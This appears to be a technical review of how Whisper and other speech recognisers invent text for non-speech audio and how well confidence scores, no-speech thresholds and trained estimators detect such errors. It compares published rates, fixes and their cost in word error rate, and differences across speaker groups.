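Whisper's default limit on mean confidence misses most audio without speech. Whisper's silence rule treats a clip as silent only if confidence is low and the no-speech probability is high. Aparin and colleagues applied this rule to UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of city sounds such as jackhammers and idling engines. With the large-v3 model, 96% of the clips passed as speech, and with the small model 67% did, often because confidence was too high.

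Recordings without speech make a cleaner test than noisy or accented speech because the correct transcript is empty, so nobody has to decide whether a wrong word is a mishearing or a hallucination.

### Why the published rates differ

Results for the same model can differ widely, mostly because studies use different clips, filters and definitions of what counts as text. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025) ran large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech and got text for 40.3% of them. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (*Calm-Whisper*, 2025) got text for 99.97% of UrbanSound8K clips. All the rates in the table are for large-v3.

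| Clips | Filter | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K | None reported | Any output | 99.97% |
| UrbanSound8K | Whisper's silence rule | Scores that pass the rule | 95.98% |
| UrbanSound8K | No-speech probability above 0.6 | Any output | 76.08% |
| 1,168 clips from FSD50K (everyday sounds) | None | Words | 89.9% |
| 26,963 clips from three collections | Whisper's silence rule | Scores that pass the rule | 86.88% |
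| 630 clips of silence, noise and music | None | Letters | 77.0% |
| 301,317 clips, mostly from AudioSet | Whisper's defaults, at temperature 0 | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |

On UrbanSound8K, the rate falls as the filter gets stricter. Wang and colleagues counted any output at all. The silence rule that Aparin and colleagues applied removed only 4% of clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* discarded text whenever the no-speech probability exceeded 0.6, however confident the decoder was, and 76.08% of clips still had text. (Aparin and colleagues also give a rate of 95.2% for UrbanSound8K, but only 95.98% fits their pooled rate of 86.88%.)

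Counting punctuation as output can change a hallucination rate considerably. Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, but wrote something, even if only a full stop, for all of them. A default setting that prevents Whisper from choosing the end-of-transcript token first may be partly responsible. But it doesn't explain the words, because unmodified models wrote them just as often when Borodin and colleagues removed this restriction.

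Aparin and colleagues calculated their rate from the two scores without counting text, so an output of only a full stop would count as a failure if the model was confident in it. Their pooled test set includes some FSD50K clips that contain speech or music. Removing these clips lowered the FSD50K rate only from 75.0% to 73.6%, so they explain little of it.

The mix of sounds in the test set affects the rate more. In Borodin and colleagues' test, which produced the 77.0% result, large-v3 wrote words for 25% of silent clips, 60% of short sound events, and 97% of both city sounds and music. A test set with more silence would have produced a lower rate.

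The 40.3% is harder to explain. About 84% of the clips came from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second YouTube extracts, and Barański and colleagues removed all music. They kept Whisper's other default settings, so the silence rule was probably active. Clip length may also have lowered the rate. When they cut or repeated 200 recordings to fixed lengths, large-v3 produced text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips. UrbanSound8K clips last four seconds at most. But in a separate test on 8,272 ten-second AudioSet clips, the overall rate works out at about 41%, so the 200 recordings weren't typical, and length can't explain the whole difference.

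Other recognisers also produce text when there is no speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%. Recognisers that use CTC, which has a blank symbol, usually do better. Borodin and colleagues tested five on their 630 clips and found that they produced text for between 11.1% and 61.4% of them, usually a short fragment rather than a fluent sentence.

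### Which condition fails

Aparin and colleagues report that the non-speech clips Whisper fails to detect often combine a high average log probability with an unexpectedly low no-speech probability, so they meet neither condition for removing the text.

*Hallucination Space Projection* used only the no-speech probability on UrbanSound8K, while Aparin and colleagues also used the average log probability. Comparing the two sets of results gives a rough idea of how much each condition contributes. Any additional clips that passed under the two-score rule must have had a high no-speech probability and an average log probability above −1.

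| UrbanSound8K clips | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept because the no-speech probability was too low | 12% | 76% |
| Kept only because the average log probability was too high | 55% | 20% |
| Removed | 33% | 4% |

The small model gave about 88% of clips a no-speech probability above 0.6, but the decoder's mean confidence prevented the removal of 62% of those clips, which is the main reason the rule fails for this model. Large-v3 gave only 24% of clips a no-speech probability above 0.6, and mean confidence prevented the removal of 83% of those.

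These estimates combine experiments by two research groups, so small differences in software could affect them. Decoding settings should matter little, because Whisper calculates the no-speech probability before it generates any text. The same comparison isn't possible for FSD50K. The projection paper gives the same rate, 21.35%, for the small and large-v3 models, and the large-v3 rate rises slightly when the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.5. A lower threshold can only remove more text, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

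Very short transcripts make the confidence limit even weaker. Wang and colleagues found that large-v3 transcribed 55.2% of UrbanSound8K clips as the single word "so". Suppose the decoder gives "so" a probability of 0.2 and the end token 0.9. Whisper includes the end token in its average, so leaving timestamps aside, the result is

$$\frac{\ln 0.2 + \ln 0.9}{2} = -0.86$$

This passes the limit of −1. With the end token at 0.9, "so" needs a probability of only about 0.15 to pass.

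A stricter threshold would catch more of these clips. The experiments tested mean confidence only at −1, Whisper's default. They show that this default fails, but not how well the score could do at the best threshold.

### The no-speech probability on its own

Borodin and colleagues tested several other ways to stop Whisper small from inventing text. They used 630 non-speech clips, ranging from digital silence to instrumental music, and 430 speech clips, some clean and some with background noise, altered speed or several people talking at once. For each signal, they chose the threshold that removed the most invented text while rejecting no more than 10% of the speech clips.

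| Signal | Non-speech clips that still had words |
|---|---|
| None | 96.2% |
| Lead of the end-of-transcript token over text | 89.8% |
| No-speech probability | 4.3% |
| Separate voice activity detector | 1.3% |
| Classifier on the decoder's internal state | 0.0% |

Filtering by the no-speech probability reduced the number of clips with invented words from 606 to about 27. Whisper already calculates this probability for every window, but its default rule also requires low confidence, which leaves much of the information unused. The extra requirement is reasonable if the aim is to lose almost no speech, since a 10% loss is high for a transcription service. In a recording of 1,000 windows, 50 of them without speech, filtering by the no-speech probability alone would prevent invented words in about 46 windows but could delete up to 95 windows of real speech.

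*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* found that Whisper's scores detected hallucinations poorly on clips that contain no speech. It concludes that the scores can't distinguish hallucinations from the general effects of poor audio.

The figures in the table are also probably optimistic, because Borodin and colleagues inspected these clips while developing their methods, and used them both to choose each threshold and to report the results. The classifier's perfect score needs particular caution because its training and test clips, though different, came from the same collections. All the speech came from FLEURS and none of the other sounds did, so the classifier may have learned to recognise FLEURS recordings as well as speech.

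Another method from Borodin and colleagues uses examples of speech and non-speech to adjust how the model scores the end token. On the development clips, it eliminated invented words but left 35.6% of the speech clips without a transcript. They then froze their methods and tested some of them on 300 new non-speech clips and 300 new speech clips. The improvement didn't carry over to the new non-speech clips, where this method produced 35.4 invented words per minute, more than the 32.5 from the unmodified model. They didn't run the no-speech probability, the voice activity detector or the classifier on the new clips.

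The best signal may also depend on model size. Borodin and colleagues compared the raw scores of the no-speech and end tokens at the point where the first word would appear, slightly later than where Whisper normally reads the no-speech probability. For large-v3, the end token separated speech from non-speech with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 81.4% for the no-speech token. For Whisper small, the no-speech token did better, with 87.8% against 83.5% for the end token.

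### Lowering the no-speech threshold

Whisper's threshold of 0.6 for the no-speech probability is probably too high, at least for the medium and large-v3 models. *Hallucination Space Projection* tried several thresholds without also requiring low confidence. The table shows how much non-speech audio still produced text and how much read speech the filter wrongly rejected. The medium model's figures are averages over several collections.

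| Threshold | Medium: non-speech kept | Medium: speech rejected | Large-v3: UrbanSound8K kept | Large-v3: clean speech rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.80% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.35% | 72.6% | 0.08% |
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 0.14% | 76.1% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.09% | 79.6% | 0.04% |
| 0.9 | Not reported | Not reported | 89.5% | 0.00% |

For the medium model, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 removed more than half of the remaining cases of invented text and rejected less than 1% of speech. The gain for large-v3 was much smaller, and the paper concludes that changing the threshold isn't enough. But it tested large-v3 only down to 0.5, and at that threshold the filter rejected fewer than one in a thousand clean speech clips.

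Another result in the same paper suggests that a much lower threshold would work on large-v3. The projection method changes the decoder's internal state only if the original no-speech probability is at least 0.05, and otherwise keeps the original text. With this method, only 2.74% of UrbanSound8K clips still had text. Large-v3 writes something for nearly every clip, so no more than about 2.74% of them can have had an original no-speech probability below 0.05. Rejecting every clip at or above 0.05 would therefore have removed at least 97% of the invented transcripts.

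The same reasoning gives a minimum false alarm rate for a plain threshold of 0.05. The projection method rejected 2.86% of clean audiobook clips, all of which must have had a no-speech probability of at least 0.05. A plain threshold would reject those clips and possibly many others that the method correctly kept, though the paper's results don't show how many. It would probably reject faint or noisy speech more often than these clear readings.

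Some Whisper users cannot adjust these thresholds. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for running models in production, has no settings for no-speech probability, average log probability or compression ratio.

### Changing the model and what it costs

Other methods change the model's behavior so that, on audio without speech, it writes less text or gives a higher no-speech probability. The table compares four of them on large-v3. The starting failure rates differ because the papers count failures differently. The word error rates are for audiobooks.

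| Change | Failures on UrbanSound8K | WER, clean audiobooks | WER, harder audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attention heads switched off | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% | 4.07% → 5.98% |
| The same three heads retrained | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% | 4.07% → 4.13% |
| Hidden-state projection | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 5.87% → 6.57% |
| Steering with sparse features | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% | 4.02% → 7.58% |

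An attention head is one of several parallel parts of a layer that determine which earlier information the layer uses. Wang and colleagues switched off each of the 20 heads in Whisper's decoder in turn, across all its layers, and found three that contributed most to the invented text. They then retrained only those heads, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. Of the methods in the table, this one raised the word error rate the least. Retraining the whole decoder on the same audio cut the failure rate to 0.01% but raised the word error rate to 100%.

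The projection method compares the decoder's internal states on non-speech clips that produce text with its states on those that Whisper correctly rejects. It finds the main directions in which the states differ and removes those components before the decoder continues. This raises the no-speech probability, so the ordinary threshold can reject more clips. Limiting the method to clips whose no-speech probability starts at 0.05 or above is important because applying it to every clip reduced failures on UrbanSound8K to 0.87% but rejected 10.50% of clean audiobook clips instead of 2.86%.

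Aparin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the encoder's internal activity as thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They adjusted a few features linked to missed clips, which reduced transcription accuracy far more in Mandarin than in English. On Mandarin speech from FLEURS, the character error rate rose from 9.29% to 59.92%, possibly because the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech.

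Results for an earlier version of this method conflict. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) reports a 70% reduction in false speech detections with almost no increase in word error rate. But when Borodin and colleagues tested the released autoencoder for Whisper small at its normal strength, the share of non-speech clips for which Whisper produced words fell only from 96.2% to 94.6%. It reached zero only at a strength where the word error rate was 100%. If the original result was based on Whisper's scores, as in the later study, the method may have changed the scores without stopping Whisper from producing text.

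A simpler approach is to add a constant to the end token's raw score, which makes the decoder more likely to stop. Borodin and colleagues added 5 on Whisper small, which multiplies the end token's odds by about 148. On the development clips, 24.3% of non-speech clips still had invented words, and 7.4% of speech clips had empty transcripts. On the new clips, invented words fell from 32.5 to 10.1 per minute of non-speech audio, but deleted words rose from 1.6 to 17.6 per minute of speech.

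With equal amounts of speech and non-speech, that trade is worthwhile only if an invented word is more than about 70% as harmful as a deleted one. With nine times as much speech as non-speech, the decoder deletes more than six extra words for each invented word it avoids.

Deletions can also occur mainly in unfamiliar speech. Borodin and colleagues retrained the weights that score the end token, which reduced the share of new non-speech clips for which the model wrote words from 91.7% to 3.3%. The retrained model also wrote nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 42.7% of speech clips with loud noise and 38.7% of clips with accented speech.

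Zolkepli argues that training only on non-speech audio teaches a model to suppress text without teaching it when text is appropriate. A version of Whisper turbo that another group had fine-tuned on Malay, with non-speech audio included, wrote words for only 9.3% of the FSD50K clips. But when people actually said the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, it recovered only 41.1% of them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli added synthetic recordings of those phrases to the training data, so that the model would sometimes have to write "thank you for watching" and sometimes leave it out. The best resulting model recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases and wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips, down from 61.9%. It still wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without voices, down from 99.9%.

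## When does ordinary speech set off a false alarm?

A threshold on mean confidence can flag a familiar recording that the decoder transcribed perfectly, perhaps because two spellings of a name were equally plausible or the speaker said only two words. Some training methods also keep the scores of correct tokens low. In a test of nine recognisers on ordinary recordings, about half of the words flagged for low confidence were correct. Similarly, filters meant to remove invented text sometimes delete real speech.

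### Several right ways to write a word

"Catherine" and "Katherine" sound the same, so a decoder may split its probability between them and give the name a confidence score of about 0.5, even if the recording is perfectly clear. Capitalization has the same effect, since "cat" loses probability to "Cat". *Pisets* leaves a correction for this to future work.

Numbers can be written in digits or words, and a foreign name can be written in either of two alphabets. When *Pisets* compares the transcripts of two recognisers, it ignores places where one used English letters and the other Russian, since both versions are probably valid. Whisper's token probabilities are not adjusted in this way, so the alternative spelling lowers the confidence score.

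A rare name can score low even if it has only one spelling. Suppose the text so far makes a common word 20 times as likely as a certain surname, but the sound fits the surname 20 times as well. By Bayes' rule, each gets a probability of about 0.5 if nothing else competes. The decoder may well write the surname correctly, but with a score that looks like a guess.

The effect of one such word depends on the length of the utterance. In the table, one correct word has a probability of 0.5 because two spellings compete, and every other token has a probability of 0.9.

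| Tokens in the utterance | Geometric mean | Flagged at a threshold of 0.75? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.74 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.78 | No |
| 10 | 0.85 | No |

A two-token greeting that includes the name sets off an alarm, while a ten-token sentence with the same name passes. Using the minimum instead of the mean would flag all four utterances, because the minimum is 0.5 at every length. Adding the probabilities of the two spellings would solve the problem, raising the shortest utterance's score from 0.67 to about 0.95.

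The speaker's emotional state may also affect confidence. *ASR and Emotional Speech* (2023) compared the word confidence scores of two recognisers and found that the scores varied with emotion, utterance length and recogniser.

### Training that lowers the scores

Label smoothing is a training method that discourages a network from becoming too sure of itself. Normally, the training target gives the correct token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. With label smoothing, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) defines it, the target for the correct token is

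$$1 - \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.1. Every other token gets $\epsilon/|V|$. A network that matched these targets exactly would give each correct token a probability of about 0.90, so a flawless transcript would have a mean confidence of 0.90 however clear the recording. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, it would be 0.80. A threshold of 0.85 borrowed from a recogniser trained without smoothing would then flag everything.

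Smoothing seems to make right and wrong tokens harder to tell apart as well as lowering their scores, so a lower threshold probably wouldn't fully fix the problem. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on 100 hours of audiobooks with $\epsilon$ at 0.2, then trained it again without smoothing. They measured how well the softmax probabilities identified correct tokens, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. They also measured normalised cross-entropy, which is 1 for perfect scores and negative if the scores are less informative than giving every token the average accuracy.

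| Training | Test set | Word error rate | Area under curve | Normalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With smoothing | Clean audiobooks | 7.5% | 0.976 | −0.195 |
| Without smoothing | Clean audiobooks | 10.6% | 0.985 | 0.106 |
| With smoothing | Harder audiobooks | 21.6% | 0.912 | 0.131 |
| Without smoothing | Harder audiobooks | 24.6% | 0.950 | −0.131 |

Removing label smoothing improved the ranking of tokens on both test sets, although the recogniser made more errors. The last column probably results from the ceiling of about 0.80. This ceiling made the scores too low on the clean audiobooks, where well over 80% of the words were right, but happened to suit the harder ones, where accuracy was close to 80%. Smoothing therefore distorts the scores most on clear, familiar speech.

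*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) explains how label smoothing damages the confidence ranking in classifiers generally. After training with label smoothing, wrong predictions tend to have a higher top raw score than right ones with the same softmax probability. The softmax discards that difference, but rescaling the raw scores first can recover some of it. The paper isn't about speech, so it doesn't show whether rescaling works for speech decoders.

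Developers use smoothing anyway because it often makes transcripts more accurate. *Sequence-to-Sequence Speech Recognition with Time-Depth Separable Convolutions* (2019) found that it worsened the fit to held-out data but improved the word error rate. The paper's recogniser was also trained on words split into tokens in randomly chosen ways. If 10% of the training examples of a word used an unusual split, a well-fitted decoder would give the usual split a probability of only about 0.9, even when the word and its spelling are unambiguous.

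### How many flagged words are correct?

*Pisets* tested Whisper large-v3 on seven Russian lecture recordings, each 20 to 40 minutes long. It marked words as doubtful using token log probabilities, and the minimum and sum worked better than the mean. It also tried marking words where Whisper disagreed with wav2vec 2.0 or with its own transcript of a slowed-down copy of the audio. Neither method reliably beat the token probabilities, though seven recordings are too few to rule out a difference.

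Marking about 5% of the words caught 35% of the errors. The paper doesn't report how many of the marked words were correct, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The model's word error rate was 9.3%, so the errors caught made up at most about 3.3% of the words. At least a third of the marks were therefore probably false alarms.

In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann measured false alarms on ordinary speech. They ran Whisper and eight commercial recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings, which they considered typical of the audio such systems are built for. They ignored capitalisation and punctuation when judging whether a word was right, so a word that scored low only because of a doubtful capital letter counted as a false alarm.

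Between 41% and 55% of the flagged words were wrong, depending on the recogniser, and the flags caught between 36% and 64% of the errors. These figures are optimistic because Kuhn and colleagues chose the best threshold for each transcript after comparing the transcript with the correct text. The best thresholds averaged 0.55 for one recogniser and 0.94 for another. For Whisper, the average was 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across transcripts.

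For Whisper, 48% of the flags were right, and they caught 54% of the errors. In a 466-word transcript with 30 wrong words, that would mean about 16 errors flagged, 14 missed and 18 correct words flagged. Only about 4% of the correct words would be flagged, but correct words so outnumber wrong ones that false alarms would still make up about half of the flags.

Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 native German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts while listening to the recording once. Each person used three versions of an editor, which either marked low-confidence words with a wavy red underline or left them unmarked.

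| Underlining | Threshold | Words underlined | Reduction in word error rate | Usefulness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 47% | Not asked |
| Moderate | 0.70 to 0.88 | About 4% | 48% | 4.1 |
| Heavy | 0.99 | 13% to 21% | 45% | 3.3 |

The differences in error reduction were not statistically significant. With moderate underlining, the odds that people changed an error were about 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. Since they didn't correct more errors overall, the underlining may have drawn their attention away from other mistakes. With heavy underlining, this effect was not significant. The transcripts had word error rates of about 6%, so at least half of the heavy underlines must have marked correct words.

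Of the 16 people who left comments on the underlining, ten called it irritating and seven said they came to ignore it. People who could replay the audio might have found the flags more useful, because they could have checked each one. But they would also have spent time replaying words that were already right.

### Which speakers get the false alarms?

Recognisers make more mistakes on some groups of speakers than on others, and a threshold will usually flag those groups more often. This doesn't have to mean more false alarms. Suppose a recogniser gets 10% of one group's utterances wrong and 30% of another's, and in both groups the threshold flags 5% of the correct transcripts and 60% of the wrong ones. It flags 10.5% of the first group's utterances and 21.5% of the second's, although a correct transcript is equally likely to be flagged in either group. To test whether false alarms about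 transcript quality differ between groups, researchers would have to compare only the correct transcripts.

Few studies seem to have separated low confidence in correct transcripts from low confidence in wrong ones. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022) compares groups of speakers by average confidence as well as by word error rate, because confidence can be measured without a reference transcript. That makes large comparisons possible, but the average combines both kinds of low score. If a recogniser gave too little confidence to correct transcripts of one accent, this measure would make its recognition of those speakers look less accurate than it was.

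*Beyond WER* found that Whisper large-v2's average token confidence was higher in languages with more training data. It tested about ten minutes of speech in each of 20 languages, from German (13,344 hours of training data) to Basque (21 hours). A shared threshold would flag more speech in languages with less data. Some of those extra flags would be justified, because the average includes wrong tokens as well as right ones, and Whisper made more errors in those languages.

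The evidence on ethnicity covers only accuracy. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* tested recognisers on Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings labelled with the speakers' backgrounds. Whisper small had a word error rate of 18.6% for Black speakers, 10.5% for white speakers and 4.6% for Asian speakers. With Whisper large-v3, the rates were 10.3%, 9.4% and 3.3%. These gaps may partly reflect who happened to be recorded. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that speakers aged 31 to 45 have the highest error rate of any age group in the same collection. It suggests that the groups may be poorly balanced, since there is no obvious reason for people of that age to be harder to transcribe.

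When people switch languages mid-sentence, a low confidence score from Whisper may well be a correct warning that the transcript is poor. *CoSE-E* (2026) found that when Whisper had to detect the language itself, it picked one language and translated the rest of the speech into English. On mixed Chinese and English, this raised the word error rate by up to 250 percentage points.

The evidence for dysarthria, a group of speech disorders caused by neurological damage, is somewhat closer. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues scored words by how concentrated the recogniser's probabilities were, which is related to token confidence but not the same. In one of their examples, the recogniser correctly wrote "cub bear teased his papa", with "cub" at 0.91 and "bear" at 0.94. In another, it wrote "trained" when the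 speaker had said "trading", and scored the wrong word at 0.96. A threshold of 0.95 would flag "cub" and "bear", which were correct, and miss "trained".

Hernandez and colleagues gave a language model the confidence scores and told it to correct the transcripts, concentrating on low-scoring words. On spontaneous speech and personal commands from people with Parkinson's disease, the corrections improved 24.3% of the low-confidence utterances but made 12.0% worse. Among high-confidence utterances, they improved 10.1% and made 5.0% worse. These aren't false alarm rates, because some of the utterances made worse already contained errors, but the results show that acting on a low score can introduce errors into correct text.

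Ignoring the confidence scores did even more harm on another collection of dysarthric speech. A language model that corrected transcripts without the scores raised the word error rate from 10.8% to 20.0%, while one that used them lowered it slightly, to 10.6%. High scores on correct words helped protect those words from unnecessary changes. None of this work compares dysarthric speakers with other speakers or examines older speakers as a separate group.

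### What happens to flagged speech

Li, Qiu and colleagues describe two common uses of low scores, one of which is filtering training data. Developers often improve a recogniser by training it on its own transcripts of new recordings, leaving out those with low confidence. Each false alarm then discards a correct training example. If many of the discarded examples contain rare names or come from speakers the recogniser is unsure about, the next version will have less chance to learn from such speech.

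Spoken dialogue systems may also respond to a low score by asking the user to clarify. This is reasonable if a passing lorry drowned out a word, because the second attempt may be clearer. If the score was low because "Catherine" and "Katherine" sound alike, repeating the name gives the decoder no new information, and the system may keep asking.

Rejecting low-confidence cases can also widen the accuracy gap between groups, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found for classifiers outside speech recognition. A transcription service that withholds doubtful transcripts could therefore raise its average accuracy but help some groups of speakers much less than others.

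Sending flagged transcripts to a person is safer, but it takes time. Some hospitals already employ people to double-check AI transcripts, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). An experiment with children's speech suggests how much of this checking could be unnecessary, although it used other signals instead of confidence scores. In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) accepted an utterance from a conversation only if two versions of Whisper produced identical text and a language model detected nothing odd in it. At least 97% of the accepted transcripts were correct. But the method accepted only 53.8% of the correct transcripts in Dutch and 28.0% in English, so a person would have had to check the other correct transcripts unnecessarily.

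Lathouwers and colleagues checked transcripts of Dutch children reading aloud by comparing each one with the sentence the child was supposed to read. A version of Whisper fine-tuned on Dutch children's speech transcribed 75.7% of the utterances correctly, but only 42.1% passed the check. The children had misread more than half of the sentences, and an accurate transcript of a misread sentence can't match the original. Decoder confidence could cause a milder form of this problem for the same children, because a stumble or a wrong word is harder to predict from the text before it, even when the decoder transcribes it correctly.

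## Which signals do better than mean confidence?

Networks trained to predict a decoder's mistakes, and classifiers that use the decoder's internal states, usually detect those mistakes better than mean confidence does. Most of these methods need labelled examples, and some get much worse on recordings unlike those examples. They also detect wrong or invented text rather than unfamiliar audio. The most promising alternative for unfamiliar audio measures how far the network's internal representation of an input is from its representations of the training data. This has worked well in translation and summarisation, but there seems to be no published test of it on a speech recogniser.

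### Small networks trained to predict errors

A trained confidence estimator uses information from a finished recogniser to predict whether a word or a whole transcript is right. Li, Zhang and colleagues built two for an audiobook recogniser in 2021. Both use the decoder's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, its internal state, and its weighted summary of the audio at each step. The first scores individual tokens, while the second scores the whole utterance, so it can also learn signs that the decoder left words out.

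For training, they ran the recogniser on 100 hours of audiobooks and compared its output with the correct text, labelling right output 1 and wrong output 0. A recogniser makes few mistakes on recordings it was trained on, so they blanked out parts of the sound to cause more errors. The table gives the second estimator's equal error rate for separating perfect transcripts from imperfect ones.

| Test set | Transcripts with an error | Softmax | Trained estimator | Estimator with target-domain data |
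|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 31.4% | 41.97% | 21.53% | Not reported |
| Harder audiobooks | 45.2% | 38.63% | 18.43% | Not reported |
| TED talks | 72.1% | 47.66% | 23.17% | 19.21% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 82.7% | 36.59% | 28.35% | 22.77% |

The estimator roughly halved the equal error rate on audiobooks and talks, but cut it by less than a quarter on telephone conversations, which were the least like its training data. A developer would use the estimator to detect when the recogniser fails on new audio, but both were trained on audiobooks, so the new audio is out-of-distribution for the estimator too.

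The softmax scores in this experiment were also unusually weak. On the talks, they were barely better than guessing, which would give 50%. Li, Zhang and colleagues had trained the recogniser with label smoothing, which tends to make softmax scores less informative. Length probably mattered too, because a longer transcript with the same mean confidence is less likely to be perfect, and an estimator that processes the whole utterance can learn this. The gains were smaller for single words, where length matters less. The equal error rate fell from 24.07% to 18.28% on the talks and from 20.15% to 18.59% on the telephone conversations.

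The table's last column shows the effect of adding text and untranscribed recordings from the new source. The recogniser transcribed the new recordings, and Li, Zhang and colleagues treated its transcripts as correct. They then distorted the same audio, had the recogniser transcribe it again, and labelled any differences as errors. They also gave the estimator probabilities from a language model trained on text from the new source. On the talks, the recordings alone lowered the equal error rate from 23.17% to 20.05%, and the text alone to 21.97%.

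This remedy is also partly circular, because if the recogniser makes the same mistake with and without the distortion, the estimator learns to treat the mistake as correct. The recogniser got more than a quarter of the words wrong on Switchboard, so many of the labels must have been incorrect, but the estimator still improved.

The practical benefit is clearest when choosing automatic transcripts for training. Li, Zhang and colleagues took the 200 highest-scoring utterances from each test set and counted how many had at least one error.

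| Score used for selection | TED talks | Telephone conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.5% | 57.5% |
| Trained estimator | 25.5% | 23.0% |
| Estimator with target-domain data | 18.5% | 17.0% |

On the telephone conversations, the choice of score made little difference at the low end of the ranking. With every score, at least 99.5% of the 200 lowest-scoring utterances had an error, but so would 82.7% of utterances chosen at random. The estimator was therefore most useful for removing overconfident errors, which a threshold on softmax confidence misses.

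Training on the new source also helps calibration. Jia and Van hamme trained a confidence estimator on 20,000 Common Voice utterances, using information from beam search, and left the audiobook recogniser unchanged. The estimator's largest gap between word confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin was 12.15%, compared with 47.21% for softmax. But better calibration doesn't guarantee better detection. Huo and colleagues tested selective temperature scaling, which more than halved the calibration error in heavy noise but barely changed the equal error rate.

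### Retraining Whisper to score its own words

Aggarwal and colleagues replaced the small estimator with a copy of Whisper. They swapped the copy's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, for one that outputs a single number between 0 and 1. The copy takes the audio and a finished transcript, and gives the probability that each word is right. They trained its decoder on about 1,700 hours of English speech from Common Voice, with each word labelled right or wrong, and left the encoder unchanged.

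The table adds three trained methods to the earlier softmax results for Whisper-large's transcripts. The figures are again AUROCs for detecting wrong words. All three methods were trained only on Common Voice, not on the other eight sets.

| Test set | Softmax | Small estimator | Retrained Whisper-tiny | Retrained Whisper-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (English) | 86.2% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 94.4% |
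| LibriSpeech, clean set | 78.3% | 79.9% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| LibriSpeech, harder set | 80.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 69.4% | 73.2% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| FLEURS (read English) | 76.4% | 73.5% | 78.5% | 82.8% |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary English) | 73.6% | 70.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| French audiobooks | 71.1% | 70.9% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Italian audiobooks | 72.8% | 70.5% | 68.2% | 85.1% |
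| Portuguese audiobooks | 79.4% | 73.2% | 77.4% | 86.3% |

The small estimator beat softmax on Common Voice but did worse on five of the eight new datasets. (The paper's text describes it as better on every dataset, which these figures contradict.) A developer who trains such an estimator on one source and uses it on another may therefore get a worse detector than softmax, which needs no extra training.

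The retrained Whisper-large did best on every set, even in three languages missing from its confidence training. Aggarwal and colleagues credit Whisper's original training on a large and varied collection of audio, which the small estimator lacked. Whisper-tiny's results support this explanation. It did better than the small estimator on seven of the eight new sets, despite having 39 million parameters to the estimator's 96 million, but it still fell below softmax on three of them.

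The method also worked on transcripts from another company's recogniser. On LibriSpeech's harder set, the retrained Whisper-large had an AUROC of 93.8% without further training, compared with 86.2% for the recogniser's own confidence estimator.

The main drawback is having to run a second large decoder, although that decoder can process all the words of a finished transcript at once instead of one at a time. Like token confidence, the method can't score omitted words. Aggarwal and colleagues tested it only on recordings of speech, so it is unclear how it would score text that Whisper invents for recordings of an engine or an empty room.

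### Other summaries of the same probabilities

Replacing the average with another summary of the token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but the gains are small. Entropy performed about as well as mean confidence on the audiobook ensemble. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) reports the same for two newer speech language models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. In four comparisons, the areas under the precision-recall curve for mean entropy and perplexity differed by at most 0.03. Perplexity ranks transcripts exactly as mean confidence does.

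The minimum token probability has better support, but only for single words. Aggarwal and colleagues found that it beat the mean, sum, product and maximum of a word's token probabilities, which agrees with the earlier evidence on Whisper.

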